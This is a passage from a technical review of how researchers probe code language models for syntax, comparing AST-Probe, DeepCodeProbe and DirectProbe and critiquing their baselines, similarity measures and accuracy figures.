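At that point training can no longer affect the predicted d, and the raw hidden states determine the shape of the tree. The paper attributes the fall to this approach to a rotation, and says that the full vectors contain much that is unrelated to syntax. If so, the peak marks the best compromise between keeping syntax and discarding everything else, and more syntactic information may lie beyond it.

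Hewitt and Manning put no such constraint on their probe's matrix, so useless extra dimensions could shrink to nothing. The probe's accuracy on English levelled off at 64 or 128 dimensions rather than peaking. A plateau is better evidence of compactness than a peak, and the agreement on the range is encouraging.

Limisiewicz and Mareček kept the rotation but let the probe multiply each dimension by a learned weight, which *AST-Probe* does not. Their probe for distances between words in a grammatical tree kept 189 of BERT's 1,024 dimensions and reached a correlation of 0.842. With a mild penalty on the number of dimensions it kept 76 and reached 0.835, and with a stronger penalty it kept 21 and reached 0.784. The size of a subspace therefore depends on the form of the probe and on how much accuracy a researcher will give up. For code, the evidence supports the claim that 64 to 128 dimensions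 suffice for *AST-Probe*. It is untested whether the other 640 or more are free of syntax. One could test this by removing the subspace from the hidden states and retraining the probe on what is left.

### Trees without a trained probe

Earlier in 2022, *What Do They Capture?* (Wan, Sui and colleagues, 2022) obtained trees from CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT without any training. The method measures how much the model's vectors differ between each pair of neighbouring tokens, cuts the sequence at the largest difference and repeats the procedure on both parts. The vectors can be hidden states or attention weights, which show how strongly each token draws on the others. The top-down cutting is the same as above, but it uses raw differences instead of a learned d. Since there is no probe, the trees cannot come from a probe learning the task.

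| Method | F1, Python (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random cuts | 16.93 |
| CodeBERT, starting vectors | 19.13 |
| Cutting off one token at a time from the left | 26.36 |
| CodeBERT | 45.37 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 51.34 |
| GraphCodeBERT, with an added preference for nesting to the right | 54.80 |

Both models clearly beat the tree that always nests to the right. Their scores are somewhat inflated because Wan and colleagues tried several layers, attention heads and measures of difference and report the best. All the model scores in the table use attention except the one for the starting vectors.

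Hernández López and colleagues object that this compares trees of different kinds. The method produces binary trees without labels, while the real AST has labels and nodes with many children. For the 13-token snippet, cutting always gives 12 inner nodes, but the snippet's AST has only six, so at least half of the induced nodes can't match anything. The measure also represents each node by two of its leaves, one of which is sometimes chosen at random. The objection is sound, and it makes an F1 of 51 hard to interpret on its own. It matters less for the ranking of methods, since all the induced trees are binary and have the same limit.

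Their other objection is that Wan and colleagues use all the dimensions of the hidden states, including those unrelated to syntax. They suggest that this is why attention gave better trees than hidden states did, which is plausible. By the algebra above, if B kept all 768 dimensions, *AST-Probe* would cut at the same places as the untrained method does when it uses ordinary distances between hidden states. The methods differ because *AST-Probe* learns a projection, which means it needs baselines that the untrained method does not.

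In a separate experiment, Wan and colleagues did train a projection, adapting Hewitt and Manning's probe to predict the number of steps between two code tokens in the AST. The rank correlation between the predicted and true numbers was 0.60 for CodeBERT's starting vectors and 0.85 at layer 5, close to the layers where the *AST-Probe* results peak.

### Later criticism and use

In *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) criticize both studies for assuming that fewer steps in the tree mean a closer grammatical relation, and that a linear map to a smaller space preserves that relation. In their CodeBERT example, a variable `a` in an `if` condition is two steps from its neighbour `b` and four from another `a` in the `return` statement, yet its hidden state is closer to that of the other `a` (a distance of 65.78, against 85.45 for `b`).

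The example is weaker evidence against *AST-Probe* than it looks. Two occurrences of one variable ought to have similar vectors, and a learned projection is meant to remove such similarities, but Ma and colleagues report distances between the full vectors. *AST-Probe* also ranks the heights of nodes shared by neighbouring tokens rather than counting the steps between tokens. Ma and colleagues' doubt about linear maps does apply to it, and Anand and colleagues later made the same argument. Ma and colleagues also found relations between tokens easiest to detect in shallow layers, and the roles of single tokens in deep ones, so the middle-layer peak may be particular to rebuilding a tree.

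Most later researchers have used parts of the method. Majdinasab and colleagues altered the three vectors to suit small models. In their 2023 study, Karmakar and Robbes probed for narrower properties instead of the whole tree, and they attribute their lower scores partly to balanced data. An F1 score over all nodes gives common constructions the most weight, and Hernández López and colleagues propose checking which parts of the tree the probe gets wrong. They also planned to compare the subspace before and after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models* (2023) followed each layer through fine-tuning, but with its own four probing tasks.

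*AST-Probe* tests only encoders, and applying its method to decoders isn't straightforward. A node's height is the number of levels below it in the tree, and much of the code on those levels comes after the node's first tokens. A decoder's hidden states at those tokens can't depend on code that comes later.

Hernández López and colleagues hoped that models with more recoverable syntax would also do better on practical tasks, and they point out that GraphCodeBERT is slightly ahead of CodeBERT both in their test and in tasks such as code search. But its lead in their test is between 0.001 and 0.008, which is too small to be strong evidence. For English, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) finds that the syntactic features probes recover from 32 models fail to predict how the models do on targeted tests of grammar.

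*CoHalLo* (Jia, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reuses this kind of probe to find faulty lines in AI-generated Python. It fine-tunes a code model to detect programs with "hallucinations", code that looks normal but doesn't do what the user asked for. It then rebuilds a tree from the model's hidden states and compares it with the real one. Each subtree that the probe gets right adds 1 point to its tokens, or 1.5 points if it concerns control flow, and the lines with the most points rank as the most suspicious. With GraphCodeBERT, the top-ranked line was faulty in 42.5% of cases, and at least one of the top ten lines was faulty in 83.3%.

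Jia and colleagues reason that fine-tuning strengthens the syntax relevant to hallucinations and suppresses the rest, so whatever the probe can still recover must be relevant. But the same kind of probe recovers most of the tree from models that were not trained to find faults. Points are also summed over tokens, which favours long lines and deeply nested ones. All four models they compare were fine-tuned on hallucinations, so the comparison can't show what that training contributed to the ranking. They also define d as the distance from the root, which would reverse the order of the cuts, although their worked example fits the original definition by height.

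## The case for validating the representation before probing

The code models discussed so far are all transformers, and most have hidden states of 768 numbers. Many software maintenance tools use much smaller networks of other kinds, and a low probe score for one of these is hard to interpret. The network may have learned little syntax, its hidden states may be too short to predict the numbers that represent the syntax tree, or the researcher may have read the wrong layer. An untrained baseline can't separate these explanations, because if training taught the network no syntax, the trained and untrained versions will score alike however good the probe is.

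Majdinasab and colleagues therefore want researchers to check the target vectors and the hidden states before they interpret a probe's score. Their method, *DeepCodeProbe*, relies on code clones, which are pairs of programs that are copies of each other or do the same job. They expect three things of a valid set-up:

- The target vectors of clones are more alike than those of unrelated programs.
- The hidden states of clones are also more alike than those of unrelated programs.
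- Training makes the hidden states of clones more alike than they were when the network had random weights.

### Four small networks

Majdinasab and colleagues chose four models that take trees or graphs as input and had done well on their tasks. They retrained each model using the original code and data.

| Model | Task | Input | Where the probe reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST-NN | Detecting clones in C and Java | AST, cut into one small tree per statement | Recurrent and pooling layers |
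| FuncGNN | Detecting clones in Java | CFG | Graph convolution layer |
| SummarizationTF | Summarizing Java code | AST | Output of the encoder |
| CodeSumDRL | Summarizing Python code | AST and text | Encoder layer that joins the two inputs |

FuncGNN is a graph network that updates each CFG node's vector using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. It estimates how many edits would turn one program's graph into another's. The other three use recurrent networks, which process a sequence or tree step by step.

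Majdinasab and colleagues chose these layers because they expected the last representations before the output, or before a further transformation, to be the most informative. They report no comparison that would confirm this. For AST-NN, they read two layers but give one score per language.

### A more direct encoding of the tree

Majdinasab and colleagues skip the binary tree that *AST-Probe* uses, because they expect it to produce too many values for a small model. They keep the names d, c and u but build the three vectors directly from the AST or CFG:

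- d holds the position of each node, counted level by level from the top and from left to right.
- c holds the positions of each node's children or, for a CFG, the connections between nodes.
- u holds each node's label in the numerical form that the model itself uses.

For the assignment `c += 1`, the assignment node has position 1 and its three tokens have positions 2, 3 and 4. So *d* is (1, 2, 3, 4), *c* lists 2, 3 and 4 as the children of node 1, and *u* holds four label numbers.

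By this definition the direct encoding is longer than the one it replaces, which the paper doesn't discuss. *AST-Probe* needs 3n − 2 values for n code tokens, or 37 for the 13-token snippet. The snippet's AST has 19 nodes, so the direct encoding needs 19 positions, 18 children and 19 labels, or 56 values. The direct encoding is longer for any AST because it has entries for the inner nodes as well as the leaves.

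The size mismatch that worries Majdinasab and colleagues is real, but it comes mainly from hidden-layer extraction. *AST-Probe* has one hidden state per code token and predicts each value from one or two of them, so a longer program also supplies more input. AST-NN's pooling layer compresses a whole program into a single vector. A linear probe that predicted 4,000 values from 128 numbers would need 512,000 weights, regardless of which tree the values described.

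Majdinasab and colleagues also state that the new encoding is reversible, and their argument depends on this. They argue that if the tree can be rebuilt from (d, c, u), a hidden state that predicts (d, c, u) must represent the syntax. But their pseudocode for AST-NN doesn't preserve the tree. In it, d numbers the statement trees from 1, and c is a flat list of the vocabulary indices of everything below each statement's root. For example, a root whose only child Y has a child Z gets the list (Y, Z), and so does a root with two children, Y and Z. The encoding doesn't distinguish these two trees, although the rules of the language may sometimes rule one out.

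### Do clones have similar target vectors?

Researchers distinguish four types of code clones. Type 1 clones differ only in layout and comments, and Type 2 clones also differ in names. Type 3 clones have added, changed or missing statements. Type 4 clones do the same job with different syntax.

To compare two vectors a and b, Majdinasab and colleagues use cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them and ignores their length:

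cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The averages below are percentages, with clones first and non-clones second.

| Model | d | c | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST-NN, C | 64 / 57 | 17 / 12 | 43 / 4 |
| AST-NN, Java | 80 / 42 | 50 / 16 | 76 / 54 |
| FuncGNN | 90 / 57 | 86 / 36 | 82 / 68 |
| SummarizationTF | 75 / 33 | 83 / 60 | 74 / 51 |
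| CodeSumDRL | 0 / −11 | 28 / 3 | 35 / 20 |

Clones score higher in all 15 comparisons, and Majdinasab and colleagues infer that the vectors hold enough syntactic information for probing. That inference is too strong, because clones can score higher even when an encoding contains no syntax. For example, if AST-NN's d always runs from 1 to the number of statement trees, it records only how many there are. Two programs with ten statement trees each then have a similarity of 1. If one has ten and the other twenty, and the shorter vector is padded with zeros, the similarity is √(385/2870), or 0.37. Clones tend to have similar lengths, so they score higher on d in both languages, by 38 points in Java.

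Some of the figures also don't fit the described method. Positions are never negative, so no two d vectors can have a negative cosine, yet CodeSumDRL's non-clones average −11. Either the computation included a step that the paper omits, such as subtracting a mean, or the figure is wrong. Majdinasab and colleagues describe the clones as Types 1 and 2, which differ only in layout and names. Such programs have trees of the same shape, so their d vectors should be identical and score 100. The reported averages run from 0 to 90, which suggests that many pairs are looser clones. The comparison group is also unclear, because the method section compares Types 1 and 2 with Types 3 and 4, while the results section compares clones with non-clones.

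Cosine similarity has a further problem with u, and with c wherever it contains vocabulary indices, because an index is only a label's place in a list. For example, two programs might each have three nodes, a loop, an `if` and an assignment, but one uses a `for` loop and the other a `while` loop. If the vocabulary numbers `for`, `while`, `if` and the assignment as 1, 2, 3 and 4, the label vectors are (1, 3, 4) and (2, 3, 4), with a cosine of 0.98. If `while` is number 100 instead, the vectors are (1, 3, 4) and (100, 3, 4), and the cosine drops to 0.24, although the programs are the same. Even two long lists of random indices, spread evenly over a vocabulary, have a cosine of about 0.75 because all the entries are positive. Apart from exact matches, which score 1 under any numbering, these similarities have no clear meaning. Giving each label its own position in the vector, with a count of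 how often it occurs, would avoid the problem.

Clones are an awkward standard for judging an encoding of syntax in any case. In *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning*, Marchezan, Delcourt and colleagues (2026) give two Python functions that add up the rows of a matrix, one with nested loops and the other with a single call to `map`. They are clones, but a good encoding of syntax should place them far apart. Changing `>` to `<` in the three-line snippet makes it count negative numbers, so the result is not a clone of the original, but its tree has the same shape. A more direct test would be to rebuild each tree from its target vectors, using the decoding procedure in *AST-Probe*, and compare it with the real tree.

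### Do clones have similar hidden states?

Majdinasab and colleagues next compare hidden states in both the trained networks and copies with random weights. The last column below, which is not in the paper, is the clones' similarity minus the non-clones' similarity.

| Model | Clones, untrained → trained | Non-clones, untrained → trained | Gap, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST-NN, C | 4.81 → 28.89 | 1.90 → 20.38 | 2.9 → 8.5 |
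| AST-NN, Java | 0.42 → 36.43 | 0.51 → 20.12 | −0.1 → 16.3 |
| FuncGNN | 78.46 → 86.15 | 71.05 → 72.55 | 7.4 → 13.6 |
| SummarizationTF | 52.90 → 59.33 | 43.97 → 53.47 | 8.9 → 5.9 |
| CodeSumDRL | 8.71 → 19.03 | 3.19 → 11.60 | 5.5 → 7.4 |

Clones become more alike with training in every row. But in SummarizationTF, similarity rises by 9.5 points between unrelated programs and by only 6.4 between clones, so training made this model's hidden states worse at separating clones from non-clones, at least by this measure. Majdinasab and colleagues report both increases, describe them as the same pattern seen in the other models, and count all four models as validated.

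The improvements in AST-NN and FuncGNN are less informative than they look, because both models were trained to detect clones and the check uses the datasets that came with them. Such training should widen the gap. A network that had memorized which programs belong together would also produce a wider gap, so the check can't show that the models avoided memorizing their training data, as Majdinasab and colleagues conclude they did. The two summarizers provide a harder test, since their training did not involve clones. The gap grew by 1.9 points in one and shrank by 3.1 in the other.

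Changes of this size are hard to judge from averages alone. An average gap of 6 points could mean that nearly every clone pair scores slightly higher, or that a few exact copies score 100 and the rest score about the same as unrelated programs. *On the Impact of Multiple Source Code Representations on Software Engineering Tasks* (2021) plots the distribution of cosine similarities for 50,000 clone pairs and 50,000 non-clone pairs, which shows how far the two groups overlap.

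Marchezan and colleagues warn that if the unrelated programs used as negatives differ too much from the clones, a model can succeed through trivial cues. They describe BigCloneBench, a benchmark used in AST-NN's original evaluation, as mainly syntactic and lacking balanced negatives.

Even a network that has learned nothing can show a gap, as FuncGNN and SummarizationTF do in the table. Similar inputs tend to stay similar after passing through random layers. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, demonstrated this on images with a score for how far two networks agree about which inputs are alike. Two random networks scored 0.99, and a trained network compared with its own fine-tuned version scored 0.95. Cui and colleagues then removed the part of each network's similarities that a linear regression could predict from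 the inputs:

dK = K − αK⁰

K holds the similarities between hidden states, K⁰ holds those between the inputs, and α is the regression coefficient. The correction lowered the random pair's score to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72. It could also show whether a code model places clones closer together than the overlap between their trees would explain.

### When every vector points the same way

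Cosine similarity can also mislead when all of a network's hidden states share a large common part, a condition called anisotropy. Suppose each hidden state is a common vector m plus a part r of length one that belongs to the program and is perpendicular to m. Then

cos(h₁, h₂) = (M + r₁ · r₂) / (M + 1), where M = ‖m‖²

Let r₁ · r₂ be 0.2 for clones and 0 for unrelated programs. With no common part, the cosines are 0.2 and 0. With M = 3, they are 0.8 and 0.75. The cosine for clones is now much higher and would pass the check, but only because the network added the same vector to every program's representation.

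Anisotropy is severe in large code models. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) paired programs at random and measured their average cosine similarity at every layer. It never fell below 0.74 in CodeLlama, 0.84 in Qwen2.5-Coder or 0.94 in StarEncoder. As a result, the same cosine can indicate similar programs in one model and dissimilar programs in another. In *Towards Understanding the Capability of Large Language Models on Code Clone Detection*, Dou, Shan and colleagues (2023) found that the best threshold for separating clones from non-clones was 0.995 for CodeBERT and 0.8 for a general text model from OpenAI, so a pair with a cosine of 0.9 would count as a clone only in the OpenAI model.

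The problem also occurs outside transformers. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 between raw states of Mamba, a recurrent language model. The common part can also be limited to some of the vector's dimensions, as *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine between hidden states of language models.

Of the small models in *DeepCodeProbe*, FuncGNN and SummarizationTF are the most affected. Their unrelated programs already have average cosines of 71% and 44% before training, while those of AST-NN and CodeSumDRL stay below 4%. A common part might therefore explain why SummarizationTF's gap shrank. The formula above allows a rough correction, because it gives the similarity of the programs' own parts as

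r₁ · r₂ = (clone cosine − non-clone cosine) / (1 − non-clone cosine)

For SummarizationTF, the corrected value falls from 0.16 to 0.13 after training, so the common part accounts for only some of the decline. For FuncGNN it rises from 0.26 to 0.50, and it rises for the other two models too. The correction assumes that unrelated programs have nothing else in common and that all vectors have the same length, so researchers with access to the hidden states should subtract the actual mean instead.

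Diera and colleagues do this in their 2026 study. They also restrict the comparison to programs of 200 to 800 characters, because languages that differed more in code length had lower cosines (absolute correlations of 0.24 to 0.49). Code length matters for clone pairs too, since close copies are nearly the same length and unrelated programs often aren't.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders to test when such corrections are necessary. Cosine was best when an encoder spread its variance evenly over many directions. When a few directions dominated, rank-based measures did about 20% better on average. Removing the dominant directions restored most of cosine's performance, which is good evidence that those directions caused the problem.

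Anisotropy can also make useful hidden states look worthless. In *Isotropy Matters*, Diera, Galke and Scherp (2024) used cosine similarity to match comments with the code they describe, and scored each search as 1 divided by the rank of the correct program. On Ruby, Code Llama's average score rose from 0.047 to 0.523 after whitening, a transformation that evens out the variance across directions. Whitening only rescales and rotates the existing vectors, so they must already have contained the information. A probe may therefore still decode a great deal from a model that fails a clone check based on cosine similarity without whitening.

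### Fine and coarse targets

After these checks, Majdinasab and colleagues trained probes with one hidden layer, whose size they adjusted for each model. They first trained the probes to predict the full (d, c, u). Most scores were low, so they switched to a coarser target that drops d, reduces c to whether a node has any children, and uses the node's label taken directly from the AST as u. They did not use the coarser target for FuncGNN.

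| Model | Fine d (%) | Fine c (%) | Fine u (%) | Coarse c (%) | Coarse u (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST-NN, C | 8.65 | 8.63 | 8.65 | 99.17 | 62.11 |
| AST-NN, Java | 8.33 | 8.09 | 8.65 | 97.50 | 61.25 |
| FuncGNN | 43.36 | 98.51 | 39.26 | – | – |
| SummarizationTF | 13.83 | 14.79 | 14.79 | 73.64 | 60.97 |
| CodeSumDRL | 41.60 | 33.92 | 28.08 | 43.21 | 32.03 |

For AST-NN on C, accuracy on c rises from 8.6% to 99.2% without any change to the network. Majdinasab and colleagues take this to mean that small models can't represent the full syntax of a language but retain an abstraction of it that is enough for their tasks. This may be true, but the coarse question is also much easier, and comparing raw accuracies can't distinguish between the two explanations.

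AST-NN's accuracy of 99.17% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report what a probe would score by always giving the most common answer. In the three-line snippet, 13 of the 19 nodes are leaves, so always answering "no children" would be right 68% of the time. Against a baseline like that, the probe would have eliminated about 97% of the errors, an impressive result. But the pseudocode for the fine target makes one entry per statement tree, not one per node. If the coarse target does the same, the snippet has three entries, for the loop header, the `if` header and the assignment. All three have children, so always answering "has children" would be right every time. Across a whole dataset, with an occasional `break` or empty `return`, that answer might score 99%, leaving the probe almost no advantage.

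CodeSumDRL's accuracy is 43.21%, but always giving the more common answer to a yes-or-no question scores at least 50%. Either the probe did worse than a constant guess, or the paper's accuracy is not the share of correct yes-or-no answers.

The way accuracy is counted could also explain some of the low scores on the fine target. If a list of children counts as correct only when every entry is right, a probe that predicts each child with 90% accuracy, independently of the others, gets lists of three right 73% of the time and lists of ten only 35% of the time. Its score would be much lower on long lists even though its accuracy per child is the same. The paper doesn't define accuracy precisely enough to rule this out.

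The scores for d make it doubtful that the fine target measured AST-NN's knowledge of syntax. If a probe had to predict the whole vector (1, 2, 3, …), it could get nearly every entry right without using the hidden state, which it would need only to find where the vector stops. If it had to predict each statement's number separately, or get the whole vector right, the task would test counting. The 8.65% result doesn't show that the network failed to learn syntax in either case.

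The improvement in u is similarly ambiguous. The fine target uses the index of a label in AST-NN's vocabulary, and the coarse one uses the label itself. If each index stood for exactly one label, both targets would contain the same information, and the rise from 8.65% to 62.11% would come entirely from the form of the target. For example, a probe that treats indices as quantities treats indices 57 and 58 as close even if one stands for a loop and the other for a constant. If several indices share a label, the coarse task is also easier. For SummarizationTF, the paper also gives a different language for each target, Java for the fine one and Python for the coarse one, though this may be a misprint.

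Enlarging the hidden state usually doesn't improve accuracy on the fine target much. Majdinasab and colleagues increased AST-NN's layers from 128 units to 256 and then 512. For C code, accuracy on c rose from 8.6% to 15.0%, then fell to 8.7%. SummarizationTF did not improve at any size, and FuncGNN hardly changed. Only CodeSumDRL gained clearly, from 33.9% to 42.8% on c when its encoder doubled from 512 to 1,024 units. Majdinasab and colleagues attribute the limits mainly to architecture. But if too few input values had been the main problem for AST-NN, four times as many should have helped, so a flaw in the target or the probe is at least as plausible.

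FuncGNN's 98.51% on c is the most striking result with the fine target. Majdinasab and colleagues conclude that the model concentrates on the connections in the CFG, which would suit its task of estimating the edits between two graphs. However, FuncGNN receives these connections as input, and they determine which vectors its graph layer combines, even before training. Connections are also partly predictable without the network. In code without branches or loops, each statement leads to the next, and the target lists every connection in both directions, so half of it repeats the other half. A probe of an untrained FuncGNN might therefore also come close to 98%.

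### The missing comparison

Majdinasab and colleagues planned to make that comparison. In their method section, they propose training the probe on hidden states from both trained and untrained models, and they refer to experiments with both when discussing validity. But none of their tables includes a probe's accuracy on an untrained network, a measure that Hernández López and colleagues used to validate *AST-Probe*. Their only results for untrained networks are the cosine similarities, which describe hidden states and can't show what a probe with a hidden layer learned by itself.

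Majdinasab and colleagues acknowledge that their encoding may have influenced the results, that their transformation and extraction steps may leave out something needed to understand the models, and that the probe could give a distorted picture of what a model has learned. They also note that other models of similar size might behave differently, since they could study only those with public code and data. To address the risk of distortion, they cite the clone comparisons and the experiments with randomly initialized models. Their main safeguard therefore depends on cosine similarity and on probe scores that they don't report.

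The missing scores should be fairly easy to obtain. Majdinasab and colleagues published code for training the probes and repeating the validation, although they archived the repository in October 2025. Running the probes on untrained copies of the four models, and counting how often the most common answer occurs for each target, would show how much of the 98.51% for FuncGNN and the 99.17% for AST-NN depends on training.

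## The case for measuring geometry without a trained probe

Most of the probes described so far are linear or nearly so. Anand and colleagues consider this an untested assumption about how code models encode syntax. If the assumption is wrong, a low score may only mean that the probe was too simple, but a larger probe might learn the task by itself. They therefore use *DirectProbe* instead of training a probe. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) developed this method for models of English.

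Zhou and Srikumar also wanted to avoid the randomness of training. On one task, the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers varied by almost 8 points between training runs. Their linear classifier never varied by more than 0.7 points, so instability is a reason to distrust large probes but not linear ones.

### How DirectProbe works

DirectProbe groups labelled points from the bottom up:

1. Treat every training point as a cluster of its own.
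2. Find the two closest clusters that have the same label, measuring between their centres.
3. Merge them, and draw the convex hull of the result, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all its points.
4. If this hull overlaps the hull of a cluster with a different label, undo the merger and don't try that pair again.
5. Repeat until no pairs are left to try.

Two hulls are separate exactly when a flat surface fits between them. To check this, DirectProbe looks for a vector w and a number b such that

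w · x + b ≥ 1 for every point x in one cluster, and w · x + b ≤ −1 for every point x in the other

This is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

Suppose each hidden state contains a single number, +1 if the token belongs to one block of a program and −1 if it belongs to another. To test whether two tokens are in the same block, we put their numbers side by side as a point. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) get the label "same", and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) get the label "different". DirectProbe can merge the two "same" points because the line between them touches neither of the others. The line between the two "different" points would then cross that one, so they have to stay separate, which leaves three clusters for two labels.

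Zhou and Srikumar use the number of clusters to test for linearity. If there are as many clusters as labels, flat surfaces can separate the labels. If there are more, at least one label occupies several regions, and the boundary around it has to bend. They also classify new points by giving each one the label of its nearest cluster.

### Three tasks on pairs of tokens

Anand and colleagues applied DirectProbe to pairs of tokens from Python programs:

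- **Tree distance:** how many steps, from 2 to 6, separate a keyword from another token in the AST. The input is the difference between the two hidden states.
- **Siblings:** whether a keyword and another token share a parent node. The input is the two hidden states joined end to end.
- **Data flow:** whether one variable's value comes from another variable, is computed from it, or neither. The input is again the joined hidden states.

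They ran the first two tasks twice, once with any token as the keyword's partner and once with identifiers only. The identifier version is meant to test finer distinctions, such as `if x:` (distance 2) versus `if x == y:` (distance 3). After `def`, the function's name is at distance 2, a parameter at 3, and a parameter with a default value at 4.

These are the results for tree distance at the last layer:

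| Model | Partner | Clusters (5 labels) | Accuracy at distance 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | Any token | 9 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| GraphCodeBERT | Identifier | 7 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| CodeT5 | Any token | 10 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| CodeT5 | Identifier | 6 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| CodeGen (3.7 billion weights) | Any token | 11 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
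| CodeGen | Identifier | 5 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Results were better on the other tasks. With any token as partner, GraphCodeBERT's accuracy was 0.87 for siblings and 0.76 for non-siblings. On the data-flow task, its accuracy was at least 0.93 for both kinds of data flow but only 0.71 for unrelated variables. It needed four clusters for the two sibling labels and seven for the three data-flow labels.

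Anand and colleagues conclude that code models encode these relations non-linearly, so a simple probe is not enough to study them. They also conclude that the hidden states contain too little information to distinguish similar constructions, which would leave a model unable to predict which path a program will take.

### Do extra clusters mean non-linear encoding?

If DirectProbe finds more clusters than labels, flat surfaces can't separate the training points perfectly. When a flat surface does separate two labels, any combination of points with one label stays on that label's side, so DirectProbe never has to undo a merger.

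When clusters must separate labels perfectly, a single stray point can split one label's points into separate clusters. If seven points on a line are labelled A A A B A A A, the lone B splits the A's into two clusters, although a rule that always answers A would be right six times out of seven. Zhou and Srikumar report an extreme case in which RoBERTa-large, an English model, needed 1,487 clusters for 17 parts of speech, even though a linear classifier fitted 99.97% of the 16,860 training words. They suggest that researchers who accept a small error rate can discard tiny clusters as noise, but they kept all of them in their own experiments.

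Stray points probably explain some of the results for code. On the data-flow task, CodeBERT, CodeT5, PLBART and UniXcoder each have one extra cluster, containing only one of the 3,600 training points. The sizes of the other clusters also match across the four models. Since Anand and colleagues gave every model the same pairs, a single odd example is a more likely cause than four networks encoding the data in the same non-linear way.

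GraphCodeBERT's nine distance clusters are harder to dismiss, because the smaller cluster for each divided label has between 48 and 386 points. But one stray point can still split a label into two large parts, as in the A and B example. A linear classifier's training accuracy on the same pairs would show how far from linear the arrangement is, but the paper doesn't report that accuracy.

The tasks also concern relations between two tokens, and a relation can be non-linear even if each hidden state encodes its own token's properties linearly. In the two-block example, each token's block is encoded as one number, which a linear probe could read perfectly. DirectProbe still finds an extra cluster because the labels "same" and "different" depend on how the two tokens' numbers combine.

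Tree distance has a similar problem. Hewitt and Manning's probe, which *AST-Probe* adapts, projects hidden states linearly and takes the squared distance between the projections. If tree distance is encoded this way, pairs at tree distance 2 can lie on a shell inside the shell for distance 3, and no flat surface can separate the two. Extra clusters are therefore compatible with these probes' assumptions. Anand and colleagues cite the link between squared distance and tree distance as their reason for using differences between hidden states.

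They also write that all models form significantly more clusters than labels on all three tasks, usually twice as many. But in the main distance table, the four largest of the eight models have exactly five clusters when the partner is an identifier. With the appendix results included, the larger models have five clusters in all 12 layers tested, and the smaller ones in only 4 of 20.

The length of the hidden states may explain this difference. With d numbers per point, a flat surface can usually separate up to about 2(d + 1) randomly placed points, even if their labels are random. That limit is about 1,538 points for the smaller models, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, and at least 2,050 for the larger models, which use 1,024 or more. Each pair of distance labels has about 2,080 training points, so separation gets much easier with longer hidden states, whatever they encode. But length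 can't be the whole explanation, because every model needs at least nine clusters when any token can be the partner.

### Is the accuracy really poor?

GraphCodeBERT's 0.57 at distance 6 is well above the 0.20 expected from guessing among five equally common distances. Nearest-cluster accuracy also tends to underestimate what a classifier could decode. In Zhou and Srikumar's work, it was less than 4 points below the best classifier they found in tasks on single words, but 4 to 9 points below in the two tasks on pairs of words, and all three code tasks use pairs.

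DirectProbe needs baselines too. It builds its clusters from labelled examples, so its accuracy can come from recognizing tokens. For instance, it could learn that `def` and `:` are usually the same distance apart, which wouldn't show that the network has parsed the function. Anand and colleagues don't report baselines with an untrained network or random labels.

The main tables also make the models look worse by covering only the last layer, whereas *AST-Probe* recovered the most syntax from middle layers. The same pattern appears in the appendix of Anand and colleagues' paper. With any token as partner, UniXcoder's average accuracy on tree distance is 0.75 at layer 5 and 0.47 at layer 12. With identifiers, GraphCodeBERT's average is 0.67 at layer 5 and 0.61 at the last layer. GraphCodeBERT's layer 5 also has exactly five clusters, which means that it encodes the relation linearly by DirectProbe's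 own standard.

*Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, measured every layer and reported accuracy instead of cluster counts. It compared a transformer, RoCoder, with CodeSSM, which replaces attention with a fixed filter over the sequence. The two models are similar in size and were trained on the same amount of data. RoCoder's accuracy fell in its final layers, as in the earlier study. CodeSSM captured syntax better than RoCoder before fine-tuning, but when both were fine-tuned to infer variable types, CodeSSM lost short-range syntax while RoCoder got better at capturing it. This limits Anand and colleagues' claim that fine-tuned models encode syntax worse, since the effect can depend on the architecture and the task.

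If a linear probe succeeds on new programs, the property is linearly decodable to that extent, and researchers don't have to assume linearity. The assumption matters when a score is low, or when researchers compare two models that may encode the same property in different ways. The simplest way to test it is to train a larger probe on the same hidden states and measure the gain. Troshin and Chirkova did this for code and found similar results with linear and three-layer probes.

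### The same criticism of attention studies

Anand and colleagues also examine attention weights. Earlier researchers, including Wan and colleagues, usually counted two tokens as connected if the weight between them exceeded 0.3, a threshold that discards more than 99.5% of the weights. Most of the remaining connections match real syntactic relations, so precision is high, but they miss most such relations, so recall is very low. The heads (separate sets of attention weights) with the highest precision often just link each token to the next one, which is nearly always related to it.

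A threshold of 0.05 gave most heads their best balance of precision and recall. It still discards about 98% of CodeBERT's weights, but it changes the conclusions. Wan and colleagues had found that the last two layers capture syntax best, whereas with the lower threshold, the deeper layers of encoders capture syntax less well.

With this threshold, the best head in a layer recovers at most about 40% of the syntactic relations and 55% of the data-flow relations. Anand and colleagues infer that models fail to connect keywords with identifiers, because adding the relations that involve identifiers makes the syntax graph 1.5 to 2 times as costly to match, counting each missing or surplus connection as 1. If a head contains a share k of A added relations, and each token is matched with itself, the cost changes by

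(1 − k)A − kA = (1 − 2k)A

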